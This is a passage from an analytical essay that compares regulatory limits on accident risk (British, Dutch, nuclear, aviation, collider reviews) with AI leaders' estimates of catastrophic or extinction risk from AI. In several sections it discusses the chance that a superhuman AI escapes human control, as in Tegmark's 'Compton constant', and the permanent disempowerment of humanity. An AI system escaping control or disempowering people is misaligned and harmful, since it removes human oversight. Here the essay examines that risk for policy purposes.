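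Several of the lowest figures are also design targets rather than measured rates. Engineers calculate that a failure condition on an airliner will happen less than once in a billion flight-hours, but the 737 MAX shows that such a calculation can be irrelevant if they misjudge the failure's effects. Where we can compare a target with events, as with core damage, the record is somewhat worse than the target but in the same range. So the third premise is true of the limits regulators set, but less certain for the risks people actually face.

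## Limits for disasters that kill many, up to human extinction

A limit on individual risk is too lenient for a disaster that could kill everyone at once. An activity with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing everyone on Earth would just meet Britain's upper limit for the public. Yet it would cause an expected 800,000 deaths a year, and the chance of extinction within a century would be about 1 percent. Even at the broadly acceptable level of one in a million a year, the expected toll would be 8,000 deaths annually. Some regulators therefore have a separate criterion for accidents that kill many people.

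### Frequency against number of deaths

Engineers plot societal risk as an F–N curve, where F is the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people. An accident that kills 100 people also counts as one that kills at least 50, so the curve never rises as N increases. A regulator can draw a limit as a line on the same graph, and an activity fails if its curve goes above the line at any point.

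HSE has published only one point on such a line. It regards the risk from a major industrial site as intolerable if the chance of an accident killing 50 or more people is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The criterion comes from Canvey Island, an industrial area on the Thames. Parliament discussed studies of the danger there, and ministers judged that the risk was just tolerable after improvements.

Drawing a line from one point requires choosing how quickly the permitted frequency, F, should fall as the number of deaths, N, rises. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which inspectors of major chemical sites used until HSE withdrew it, assumes that frequency is inversely proportional to deaths, so an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times as rare. The line is therefore F = 0.01/N, which gives 1 in 5,000 for 50 deaths.

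The Dutch guideline for hazardous sites is F = 0.001/N² for accidents that kill ten or more people, so an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times as rare. The Dutch rule therefore treats one accident with 1,000 deaths as much worse than 100 accidents with ten deaths each, while the British line treats them as equally bad. In its guidance, HSE mentions research that questioned building this extra aversion to large accidents into the formula, and tells inspectors to rely on the expected number of deaths instead.

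In the earlier example, a chemical works has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing all 10,000 people in an imaginary town beside it. The works meets the British limit for individual risk. It also stays within HSE's published point, because its annual chance of killing at least 50 people is 1 in 10,000, half the permitted frequency. But the extended British line allows an accident with 10,000 deaths only once in a million years. The risk from the works is 100 times that limit and 10 million times the Dutch one.

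| Deaths (N or more) | British point extended, F = 0.01/N | Dutch guideline, F = 0.001/N² |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 100,000 a year |
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2.5 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a billion |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10¹⁵ |
| 8 billion | 1.3 in a trillion | 1.6 in 10²³ |

Neither criterion is an absolute limit. Dutch authorities may depart from the guideline if they give reasons. By 2009, HSE estimated that about 50 of Britain's roughly 1,400 major hazard sites exceeded its criterion. According to the withdrawn guidance, HSE's policy was not to force a site to reduce a risk that was too high only on societal grounds.

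### Why the lines break down at eight billion

The last row of the table extends the two rules to eight billion deaths, and no regulator has adopted those figures. A frequency of 1.3 in a trillion a year means one extinction in about 800 billion years, nearly 60 times the age of the universe. The Dutch figure is about 80 billion times stricter. At ten deaths the two rules differ by a factor of 100, so nearly all of the gap at eight billion comes from dividing by N² rather than N. The Dutch chose N² with accidents at industrial sites in mind.

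HSE says its criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not be valid for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. Applying it to human extinction extends it much further, because a burst dam is much more like a chemical explosion than extinction is.

Nobody could show that a technology met either figure. If a technology has run for T years without a disaster, statisticians can usually rule out only rates above about 3/T a year, with 95 percent confidence. Even 300,000 years of safe operation, roughly as long as our species has existed, would rule out only rates above 1 in 100,000 a year. A fault tree couldn't show it either, because the analysts would have to rule out every shared cause of failure more frequent than one in a trillion, including their own mistakes.

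The extended lines support a limit on extinction risk far below one in a million a year, if regulators should be at least as strict about a death in a global catastrophe as about a death in a factory explosion. How far below is unclear, and people have considered that question directly on only a few occasions.

### Compton's three in a million

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. The explosion might heat the air enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei, and the energy they released might heat the air around them, spreading the reaction until the whole atmosphere had burned. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who soon afterwards became head of the Los Alamos laboratory, was worried enough to visit Arthur Compton at his holiday home in Michigan. Compton ran the Chicago laboratory that was developing reactors to make plutonium. *Manhattan Project astrophysics*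 (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) reports that, as Compton later recalled, the two men decided they needed more experiments.

According to the novelist Pearl Buck, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been "more than approximately three in one million". She added that the calculated chance was slightly lower, so the work continued. The number first appeared in print in 1959, when Buck described her conversation with Compton in *The American Weekly*. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reproduces the passage.

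This is poor evidence of the actual risk. The Los Alamos physicists compared the energy that burning nitrogen would release with the energy that hot air would lose as radiation, in an analysis that Teller and two colleagues wrote up in 1946. They found that the loss was always greater and concluded that the fire could not spread. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) points out that their analysis contains no probability, nor anything from which to derive one.

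Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, wrote that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that ignition was impossible. Later, in 1991, he told the journalist John Horgan that Compton had never seen the calculations, according to Horgan's transcript in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. In 2000 he suggested to Kent, through a colleague, that Compton had made up his figure and that it was far too large.

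The number has also changed as people repeated it. Horgan and news reports about Max Tegmark give it as one in three million, while *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) gives it as three in 100,000, which is 90 times as high.

The story is somewhat better evidence of what Compton was willing to accept. Kent argues that Compton would surely have corrected Buck if she had misquoted him on such a subject, and Kent knows of no correction. But Buck's article also quotes Compton as saying that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to run the chance of ending humanity, which suggests he would not have accepted even a small chance. Germany had also already surrendered by the time of the first test, in July 1945.

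Even if Compton did set the limit, he did so in secret during a war. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* notes that few people knew of the fear before Buck's article. So three in a million may be the risk one official would tolerate, but it isn't a standard society has agreed to. Given the world's population in 1945, that risk would have meant about 7,000 expected deaths.

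Bethe's certainty also needs some qualification, because nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse before the test. Teller and his colleagues therefore assumed that fusion was much easier than they expected, but they still called for further work because their argument was complex and lacked a good experimental basis. Physicists at Oak Ridge made the measurements in the 1950s, years after the bomb, and confirmed the theorists' conclusion by finding that fusion was even less likely than Teller's group had assumed.

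### The collider reviews

Half a century later, physicists had to answer a similar question in public. Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at close to the speed of light. In 1999 a letter in Scientific American asked whether the machine could create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek tried to calm that fear, but he also mentioned a different disaster. He called it "not plausible", but reporters wrote about it.

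Wilczek's disaster involved strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that contain a type of quark not found in ordinary nuclei. A stable, negatively charged strangelet would attract ordinary nuclei, convert them and grow until it had consumed the planet. Brookhaven asked Wilczek and three other physicists to review the danger. They concluded that theory "firmly excluded" a catastrophe and that the evidence could "decisively rule out" a dangerous strangelet, as *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) recounts.

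The panel's evidence was that the Moon has survived 4.5 billion years of cosmic rays striking it in collisions much like those at RHIC. If RHIC were almost certain to make a dangerous strangelet, then on the panel's most cautious assumptions cosmic rays would have made about 10,000 of them on the Moon, and it could not have survived. But if RHIC had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of making one, cosmic rays would have made about one on average, and the Moon would have had a 37 percent chance of escaping. The Moon's survival therefore can't rule out a 1 in 10,000 chance that RHIC would destroy the Earth. In the first version of its report, the panel described this bound as leaving "a comfortable margin of error".

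After Kent complained, the panel removed that phrase and refined its calculation, getting a bound of 1 in 100,000 over the collider's ten-year life, or 1 in 50 billion on less cautious assumptions. It declined to say what level of risk would be acceptable. A second group, at the European laboratory CERN, used the rate at which stars explode to get a bound of 1 in 50 million over ten years. The group wrote that RHIC could therefore run safely for 500 million years, but a risk at that bound would make the destruction of the Earth more likely than not over that time.

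These figures are upper bounds, and the true risk may well be zero. Kent accepts that the theoretical arguments against strangelets are generally regarded as convincing, but he criticizes people who thought the bounds were reassuring on their own. He multiplies each bound by the six billion people then alive, which gives up to 120 expected deaths for the CERN group's bound and up to 60,000 for the panel's most cautious one. No government would have approved RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people, so Kent thinks none should have accepted a risk at that level. The leader of the CERN group called this multiplication "absurd" but, as far as Kent reports, didn't explain what should replace it.

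### Kent's limit and the asteroid test

Kent derives his limit from British policy on radioactive waste. The policy's target is a yearly chance of serious harm below one in a million, for accidents that would typically kill about five people. Killing everyone would be about a billion times worse, so the limit should be about a billion times lower, or one in 10¹⁵ a year. Extending HSE's point uses the same method, and Kent's limit is about 2,000 times stricter at the same population only because the waste policy is stricter to begin with. Counting future generations would lower his limit by another factor of ten million.

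Some officials at CERN and Brookhaven had discussed a much more lenient rule, known as the asteroid test. An asteroid big enough to threaten humanity's survival hits the Earth roughly once every 100 million to a billion years. Under this test, an artificial risk of extinction is acceptable if it is below one in a billion a year, because we already face that much risk from nature.

Kent finds the reasoning odd, though he admits that many thoughtful people accept it. Everyone alive today will die within about 120 years anyway, but an industry that killed 10,000 bystanders a year couldn't defend itself by pointing out that far more people die naturally. We can also do something about asteroids, so we don't have to accept the natural risk as it is.

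A more practical objection to Kent's limit is that applying it everywhere might stop most research. He replies that RHIC could probably have met a much stricter bound if physicists had spent more time on theory and begun with cautious trial experiments. That is plausible for a collider, because its experiments can be delayed. But Kent doesn't show how these steps would get anyone from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10¹⁵, and it is less clear that they could.

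Whatever the exact number, Kent wants society to agree on a limit before anyone calculates the risk of a particular experiment, and he wants people with no stake in the experiment to help assess that risk. His companion paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, adds that someone should be assigned to play devil's advocate. Brookhaven chose the reviewers for RHIC, and they had no agreed limit to apply. Kent knows of no attempt by the laboratory to seek new approval after the panel revised its report. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study, accepts that both groups' papers contained serious errors and notes that the press had lost interest by then and didn't return to the story.

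### When the calculation itself may be wrong

The black hole question came up again in 2008 with CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC). *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, co-author of the main safety analysis, mentioned a probability of disaster below one in 10⁴⁰ during a talk at Oxford. A probability that low would be below even the Dutch line extended to extinction, by a factor of more than 10¹⁷.

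Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why such a number shouldn't be taken at face value. A safety analysis gives the probability of disaster if its argument is sound. The probability we want also has to cover the possibility that the argument is flawed. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

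Suppose a report puts the risk of a disaster at 1 in a billion. We give its argument a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, and if it is flawed, we put the risk of disaster at 1 in 1,000. The chance that the argument is flawed and the disaster happens is then 1 in a million, a thousand times the report's own estimate. Almost all of the risk comes from the possibility that the report is wrong, so lowering its figure further would barely change the total.

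The true flaw rate is probably higher than 1 in 1,000. One statistical study estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the best, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1 to 2 percent of the time, although lives depend on the arithmetic. The CERN group's argument about strangelets had around 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error in the argument would be about 0.3 percent.

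Experts have also made mistakes of this kind in nuclear physics. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to yield between four and eight megatons. It yielded 15 because they had ignored how one form of lithium in the bomb would react. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

The RHIC reviews had a subtler flaw, which Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom noticed in 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years. People can only observe a universe in which their own planet has survived, so we would see an intact Earth whether such disasters were impossible or we had been lucky. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and calculated a risk below one in a trillion a year. This bound was lower than the CERN group's, which shows that a flawed safety argument can still have a true conclusion.

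Much therefore depends on P(X | not A), the chance of disaster if the argument fails, which nobody knows how to estimate. Ord and colleagues suppose, for illustration, that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC and that the safety argument has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. The chance of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15 percent, which they think would be bold to assume without further argument. Many physicists would call 0.15 percent absurdly high, since most imaginable ways of ending the world don't exist. HSE's line, extended to eight billion deaths, is much stricter. With a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, the yearly chance of disaster given the flaw could be no more than about 1 in 800 million, and it is hard to see how anyone could defend such a precise estimate of the effects of a mistake they don't know about.

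Physicists can reduce the problem by using several independent arguments. For the LHC, the first argument was that tiny black holes would evaporate. The second was that any that didn't evaporate would probably keep an electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have produced some that stopped inside the Earth without destroying it. The third was that if they neither evaporated nor kept a charge, either they would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or ones made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. All three arguments would have to fail for there to be a danger. If each had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance that all three failed would be 1 in a billion. In practice the arguments share some physics, so the chance of all three failing is higher than that.

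One objection is that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that, when there is no plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil is just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel out. Philosophers call a related problem Pascal's mugging, in which someone demands a sacrifice by threatening an enormous but extremely unlikely harm. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that this problem doesn't arise for AI, because the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

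For the same reason, the chance of a flawed argument matters much less for the AI leaders' estimates than for estimates of a collider's risk. Adding a one in 100,000 chance of disaster makes an estimate of one in a billion about 10,000 times larger, but raises an estimate of 10 percent only to 10.001 percent. Correcting a large error could also lower a 10 percent estimate as easily as raise it, whereas an estimate close to zero can barely fall. If an AI company claimed to have calculated a risk of one in a billion, the chance of a flawed argument would matter as much as it does for a collider.

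### Samples from Mars

Space agencies have avoided setting a limit on the chance of extinction when planning to bring rocks back from Mars. Scientists think it very unlikely that the rocks contain anything alive, and less likely still that it could harm life on Earth, but they can't rule it out. In 2012 a panel of the European Science Foundation recommended keeping the chance of releasing even one unsterilised Martian particle below one in a million, counting particles as small as 0.01 micrometres across, which is smaller than any known virus.

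This limit applies to a leak. For a leak to end humanity, the particle would also have to carry something that could survive on Earth, spread and kill everyone. If the chance of all that were, for illustration, one in a million, the overall probability would be one in a trillion, close to the extended British line. Nobody knows the real figure, but engineers can test the seals on a capsule. The core damage benchmark for nuclear reactors similarly limits an event that comes before the harm and is easier to study.

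### Tegmark's Compton constant

Tegmark's Compton constant, the chance that an AI system far more capable than people escapes human control, is also the probability of an intermediate event. In 2025 he called on AI companies to calculate it before releasing such a system. He hoped that if several companies agreed on the result, governments would find the political will for international safety rules.

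The name "Compton constant" is a little unfortunate, since Compton's own number probably didn't come from a calculation. The physicists who studied whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere had a theory to calculate from, but AI companies don't, so a company that published a Compton constant today would have to rely heavily on judgment. If the result were very small, we would have to ask how likely the company's argument was to be wrong.

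The proposal still has advantages over a percentage that an executive gives at a conference. It covers only loss of control, not misuse or dictatorship. A company would have to show its reasoning, so outsiders could challenge particular steps, as Kent did when he criticized the collider reviews. It would also have to say how often it was taking the risk. If each new system had an independent 1 percent chance of escaping, the chance that people were still in control would fall to about half after 69 systems.

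But the constant is only an estimate, and someone would still have to decide what value is too high. In Buck's story, Compton chose his limit before he heard the result. Kent recommended that the limit for colliders also be set first, because people who already know the result and want the experiment to go ahead can easily choose a limit that allows it.

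## Putting the statements and the limits on one scale

An AI leader's percentage covers a whole period, often an unstated one, while most of the regulators' limits cover a single year, so dividing the first by the second exaggerates the gap. To compare them fairly, we need the constant yearly risk that would produce the leader's figure over the whole period.

### From a total to a yearly risk

The annual hazard, h, is the chance per year that the catastrophe happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. If h stays constant, the chance of getting through H years safely is e^(−hH). The total probability of catastrophe is therefore p = 1 − e^(−hH), which we can rearrange to give:

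h = −ln(1 − p)/H

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which models an irreversible loss of human control over AI, uses the same formula with months instead of years. A hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, but the probability of catastrophe within the year is about 11 percent, because each month's hazard counts only if no catastrophe has happened already.

For a 10 percent chance over ten years, −ln(0.9) is about 0.105, so the annual hazard is about 1.1 percent. The table also uses 75 years, roughly the rest of this century. If the catastrophe kills everyone, the annual hazard is also each person's annual risk of dying from it, and we can compare it with HSE's two boundaries for a member of the public.

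| Total probability | Period | Annual hazard | Multiple of 1 in 10,000 a year | Multiple of one in a million a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 years | 1.1% | 105 | 10,500 |
| 10% | 75 years | 0.14% | 14 | 1,400 |
| 25% | 10 years | 2.9% | 288 | 28,800 |
| 25% | 75 years | 0.38% | 38 | 3,800 |

Even the row with the lowest risk is 14 times the level above which HSE would normally stop an activity. But only one statement fits a row without guesswork, and it comes from an employee, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent, so the first row is a minimum for his estimate.

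Amodei's figures need more assumptions. He gave a range of 10 to 25 percent for the chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", wording that news reports tend to leave out but *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes. Most people could survive such a catastrophe, and the quotation contains no date. The 25 percent rows show what his number would mean if he had extinction in mind, which he probably didn't.

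### If most people survive

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a disaster could kill billions and still fall far short of extinction, because people live in so many places and some depend much less on infrastructure than others. If a catastrophe kills a tenth of humanity and everyone is equally likely to be a victim, each person's annual risk of dying in it is a tenth of the annual hazard.

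For a 10 percent chance over 75 years, individual risk falls from 14 in 10,000 a year to 1.4 in 10,000. That is still slightly above the looser limit, though a 7 percent chance over the same period would be below it. For a 25 percent chance over ten years, the risk is still 29 times that limit.

A smaller disaster could easily fall within the limits on individual risk. An attack that killed a million people would kill about one person in 8,000. With a 25 percent chance of such an attack within ten years, each person's risk would be 3.6 in a million a year, within the band HSE calls tolerable if reduced. Hardly anyone would call that chance of a million deaths tolerable, so individual risk is the wrong measure here. The British line for societal risk, extended far beyond its one published point, would permit such an event once in 100 million years. The annual rate in this example is nearly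 three million times higher, though no regulator has adopted a limit for a million deaths.

### How far the leaders could be wrong

We can also convert the annual limits into total probabilities. If AI had to meet the limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, the total probability of extinction could be at most about 0.1 percent over ten years and about 0.75 percent over 75 years. With a limit of one in a million a year, it could be at most about 0.001 percent over ten years and about 0.0075 percent over 75 years.

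A leader who gives a 10 percent chance of extinction within a decade would therefore have to be overstating the risk by a factor of 100 for the industry to meet the looser limit, and by a factor of 10,000 for it to meet the stricter one. For a leader who says 25 percent, the factors are 250 and 25,000. If the leaders mean the rest of the century, the industry would meet the looser limit if they were overstating the risk by a factor of 13 (for 10 percent) or 33 (for 25 percent).

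An error of that size is plausible. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38 percent chance of extinction from AI by 2100, 26 times lower than 10 percent. That converts to about 1 in 20,000 a year, which is half the looser limit and roughly 50 times the stricter one. This estimate would put AI in HSE's middle band, where a risk is tolerable if it is reduced. The median AI expert in the same tournament gave 3 percent, about four times the looser limit. Whether AI falls in the top band could therefore depend on which group is right, and nobody has a good way to settle that yet.

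Break-even figures also help with the vagueness of Amodei's "really, really badly". If he meant a 25 percent chance within ten years, the extinction risk alone reaches the looser limit when just 1 in 250 of the bad outcomes he had in mind would kill everyone. If he meant within 75 years, the share would have to be about 1 in 33. Someone who thinks dictatorship or economic collapse is far more likely than extinction could believe the share is lower, but would need to be quite confident of that.

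### Where Russell's ratios come from

Stuart Russell has made the comparison several times, with different limits and ratios. In December 2025 he asked AI companies to prove that they could reduce the yearly risk of losing control to one in 100 million, "in line with nuclear reactor requirements" (Cumming 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, a press release from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute). The American benchmark for core damage is 10,000 times as high, at one in 10,000 per reactor-year.

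Russell explained his reasoning that month on Steven Bartlett's podcast, The Diary Of A CEO. He said that society accepts a one in a million chance per year of a nuclear meltdown and that some plants achieve one in 10 million. He reasoned that the limit for extinction should be lower because extinction is much worse than a meltdown. He put the background risk from giant asteroids at around one extinction-level event in 500 million to a billion years. He settled on a limit of one in 100 million, which is between the risk from the best reactors and the risk from asteroids.

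His limit is therefore a judgment based partly on what he thinks good reactors achieve. In the same interview he said nuclear plants started at about one in 10,000 years and improved by a factor of 100 or 1,000. That starting point matches the benchmark the NRC still uses. The improved figures could be right for the calculated risk of some designs, but the world's reactors have actually suffered core damage about once in 4,000 to 6,700 reactor-years.

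| Report of Russell's remarks | Yearly risk of a meltdown | Yearly limit for AI | Leaders' probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Diary Of A CEO, December 2025 | One in a million; one in 10 million at best | One in 100 million | 25% | "Multiple millions" |
| Whitworth, December 2025 | One in 10 million | One in 100 million to one in a billion | 10–25%, listed by Whitworth | 100,000 to a million |
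| Koch, January 2026 | One in a million | One in 100 million | One in ten | 10 million |

The largest ratio comes from a talk in Munich. Koch, in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, reports that Russell compared a risk of one in ten with a limit of one in 100 million and found the industry off by a factor of 10 million. The division is correct, but the limit is annual and the 10 percent chance has no stated period, so the ratio holds only if the 10 percent is also an annual risk. If it covers ten years, the ratio is about a million, and if it covers 75 years, about 140,000.

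Russell gave a lower range in an interview with the journalist Damian Whitworth, who reports him saying that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow" (*We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*). A yearly risk of 0.1 percent would explain both ends of this range, since it is 100,000 times one in 100 million and a million times one in a billion. Spreading a 10 percent chance over a century gives about the same yearly risk, so Russell may have converted the units here. But dividing an unconverted 10 percent by his two meltdown figures, one in a million and one in 10 million, gives the same range. The interview doesn't show which calculation he did.

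Whichever it was, the result depends heavily on the nuclear figure he started from. In that interview he made the limit for extinction 10 to 100 times stricter than the limit for a meltdown. Applying the same step to the American benchmark of 1 in 10,000 gives an extinction limit of 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million a year. A yearly risk of 0.1 percent is 100 to 1,000 times that limit, and the multiple he claimed was a thousand times larger. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) does use the American figure in its case for requiring AI developers to demonstrate safety, but it overstates the figure's legal force by describing it as something reactor designs must meet.

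Russell's limit is strict for a reactor but lenient for human extinction. A one in 100 million chance each year of killing eight billion people works out to 80 expected deaths a year. The British societal line, extended to extinction, is about 8,000 times stricter. Using that line would give a much larger ratio than any of Russell's, even after converting the units.

### The claim that AI is 4,000 times riskier than flying

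Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, compares AI with airliners instead of reactors. Noetel, a psychologist at the University of Queensland, reports that 94 percent of 933 Australians surveyed expect AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. He writes that expert forecasters put the risk from AI at least 4,000 times higher than that standard, and AI experts put it 30,000 times higher. The University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) repeats the claim and cites a technical report on the survey.

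Noetel's two main inputs are the roughly 150 people killed each year on commercial flights and forecasters' estimate of a 2 to 12 percent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. Multiplying 150 by 4,000 gives 600,000 deaths a year. This matches his comparison to five Dreamliners crashing every day, if each carries about 330 people.

It is less obvious how a 2 percent chance becomes 600,000 deaths a year, about 4,000 times the toll from aviation. Spread over 75 years, a 2 percent chance is about 0.027 percent a year. If the catastrophe killed everyone, the expected toll would be about 2.2 million deaths a year, or 14,000 times the toll from aviation. If it killed a tenth of humanity, the expected toll would be about 215,000 deaths a year, or 1,400 times the toll from aviation.

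A mixture of the two comes much closer. Suppose that the 2 and 12 percent are chances of a disaster that kills at least a tenth of humanity, and that the chances of extinction are the 0.38 and 3 percent from the 2022 tournament. The forecasters' estimates then work out like this:

1. Extinction: 0.38 percent of 8 billion is about 30 million expected deaths.
2. A lesser catastrophe: the remaining 1.62 percent, multiplied by 800 million deaths, is about 13 million.
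3. The total is about 43 million, or 580,000 a year over 75 years.
4. Dividing by 150 gives a ratio of about 3,900.

The same steps with the experts' 12 and 3 percent give 4.2 million deaths a year and a ratio of about 28,000. Both results are close to the published ones, so the researchers probably did something similar, although Noetel's article doesn't show the calculation.

The arithmetic seems sound, but Noetel misleadingly describes the result as the risk Australians "currently face". The 600,000 deaths are a yearly average over the rest of the century for a disaster that, on these forecasts, probably won't happen. The forecasts don't imply that today's AI systems are this dangerous.

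Aviation is also a very demanding standard. Averaged over everyone on Earth, 150 deaths a year is a risk of about 2 in 100 million per person. AI could be 4,000 times riskier than that, at 7.5 in 100,000, and still be in HSE's tolerable band, just below the British limit of 1 in 10,000. The experts' figure of 30,000 times the aviation risk is nearly six times the limit.

The ratio also changes if we compare AI with the risk to frequent flyers. Noetel puts the risk of death at 1 in 30 million per flight, so someone who takes 20 flights a year has a 1 in 1.5 million chance of dying in a crash each year. For that person, AI is about 110 times riskier than flying, rather than 4,000 times.

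### A danger that may come only once

A constant yearly risk makes sense for a reactor, which can fail in any year it runs, but much of the danger from AI may come during one transition. In *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*, Gardels quotes Russell's account of the chief executives' position, which is that if they succeed in creating artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds the human mind, there is a "10, 20, 25, even 50% chance" of extinction. Russell's paraphrase is stronger than Amodei's own words, which didn't mention extinction.

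If the probabilities are conditional in this way, we have to multiply them by the chance that anyone builds AGI. If that chance is 50 percent within ten years, a 10 percent risk given AGI becomes a 5 percent risk overall, or about 0.5 percent a year. That is half the hazard in the first row of the table, but still about 50 times the looser limit.

Averaging can also hide a few months of high risk. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) borrows a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which 18 months of very rapid AI progress carry a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Both numbers are illustrative. The average hazard is 7.7 percent a month, with most of the danger assumed to come late in the period. Spread over 75 years, the same 75 percent chance is an average hazard of only 1.8 percent a year.

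Averaging a stated probability over more years lowers the annual risk, which favours the developers. But a single 10 percent chance of death also exceeds a lifetime's allowance of risk, which may be the better comparison for a one-time danger. Someone who faced the maximum annual risk Britain tolerates for 75 years would accumulate a total risk of about 0.75 percent, and 10 percent is about 13 times that.

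Industries sometimes tolerate a high risk for a short time. *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), published by MIRI, a nonprofit that warns against building superintelligence, describes this practice in oil and gas. Well-run companies may live with an unacceptable risk for a while if they monitor it carefully and have scheduled the repair, though the most serious risks may force them to shut down the whole plant. An AI developer would find it hard to claim the same allowance, because the repair would be a method for controlling superintelligence, and Hubinger says Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for that.

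*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* separates two kinds of danger that a yearly figure combines: "state hazard," which comes from existing models and accumulates every month, and "step hazard," which comes from training a more powerful model before anyone knows how it will behave. A yearly limit works well for state hazard but badly for step hazard, because a company could meet it just by waiting. If each new generation of models had a 1 percent chance of causing extinction, a company that trained one generation a year would exceed the looser limit a hundredfold, but it could meet the limit by training one a century, even though each generation would be just as dangerous. A limit per generation would make more sense for step hazard, much as aviation uses a limit per flight-hour.

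### One plant or a whole industry

The core damage benchmark applies to one reactor, while the leaders' percentages cover AI development worldwide. If each of the world's 400 or so reactors just met the benchmark, the chance of core damage somewhere would be about 4 percent a year, higher than any annual hazard in the first table. People tolerate this risk because core damage usually kills few people or none.

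To compare one AI developer with one plant, we would have to divide the total risk among the developers. If ten companies are equally dangerous, a 10 percent chance of extinction over ten years comes to about 0.1 percent a year for each, ten times the looser British limit. If the same 10 percent chance is spread over 75 years, each company's share is 1.4 times the limit, or just below it if there are 15 companies. Real developers aren't equally dangerous, so an equal split is only a rough guide.

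There is also a good argument against dividing at all. A nuclear plant mainly endangers people who live near it, and few people live near ten plants. But every AI developer could endanger everyone on Earth, so each person bears the combined risk, no matter how many companies it is split among.

### Catastrophes without deaths

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that "doom" generally includes outcomes other than extinction, such as the permanent disempowerment of humanity. The British limits count only deaths. If we convert only the fatal part of a leader's estimate, we ignore outcomes that many people would consider nearly as bad as extinction. To include disempowerment, we have to choose how many deaths it is equivalent to, and we can't derive that number from accident statistics.

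The American nuclear safety goals have a similar gap, because they leave out contaminated land. But Koessler and colleagues explain that regulators can define severity by measures other than deaths, such as economic damage or an event like a successful cyberattack. Russell's advice to governments on NDTV would require a limit for the loss of self-government, but nobody has set one. Without it, a permanent AI-backed dictatorship that killed nobody would comply with the British limits, however likely it was.

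## Whether benefits and consent justify a higher limit

People accept much more risk from some activities than from others. A mountaineer may choose a yearly risk of death that no regulator would let a factory impose on its neighbours. The argument's fifth premise is that nothing about AI's benefits or circumstances justifies a much higher limit. Developers could dispute this by showing that AI's benefits are large enough, or that the people exposed to the danger have agreed to it.

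### What makes people accept a risk

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), Chauncey Starr, who later proposed limits for nuclear plants, looked for patterns in accident statistics. He assumed that society balances a technology's benefits against its deaths by trial and error, so the death rates people live with show what they find acceptable. He estimated that, for the same benefit, people accept roughly a thousand times as much risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing, as from involuntary ones, such as public electricity supply. Accepted risk also rose with roughly the cube of the benefit, so people would accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

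Starr fitted the cube rule to ordinary activities that kill a few people at a time. If it also held for AI, a technology ten times as beneficial as electricity could be a thousand times as deadly and still be acceptable. He also thought people use the death rate from disease, then a little under 1 percent a year in the United States, as a yardstick for voluntary risks. A 10 percent chance of extinction over ten years is about 1.05 percent a year, so it would be high even for a risk people had chosen.

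People may live with a risk without accepting it, because they don't know about the danger or have no alternative. Starr recognised part of this problem, noting that authorities or dogma can influence how people see involuntary risks.

In 1978 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and his colleagues asked 76 people, recruited through the League of Women Voters in Oregon, to rate the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. The participants thought most of the existing risks were too high. They would accept more risk from more beneficial activities, as Starr had found, but voluntariness was only one of several other factors that mattered. They were also stricter about risks that were new, poorly understood or hard to control, and about those they dreaded or that could kill many people at once.

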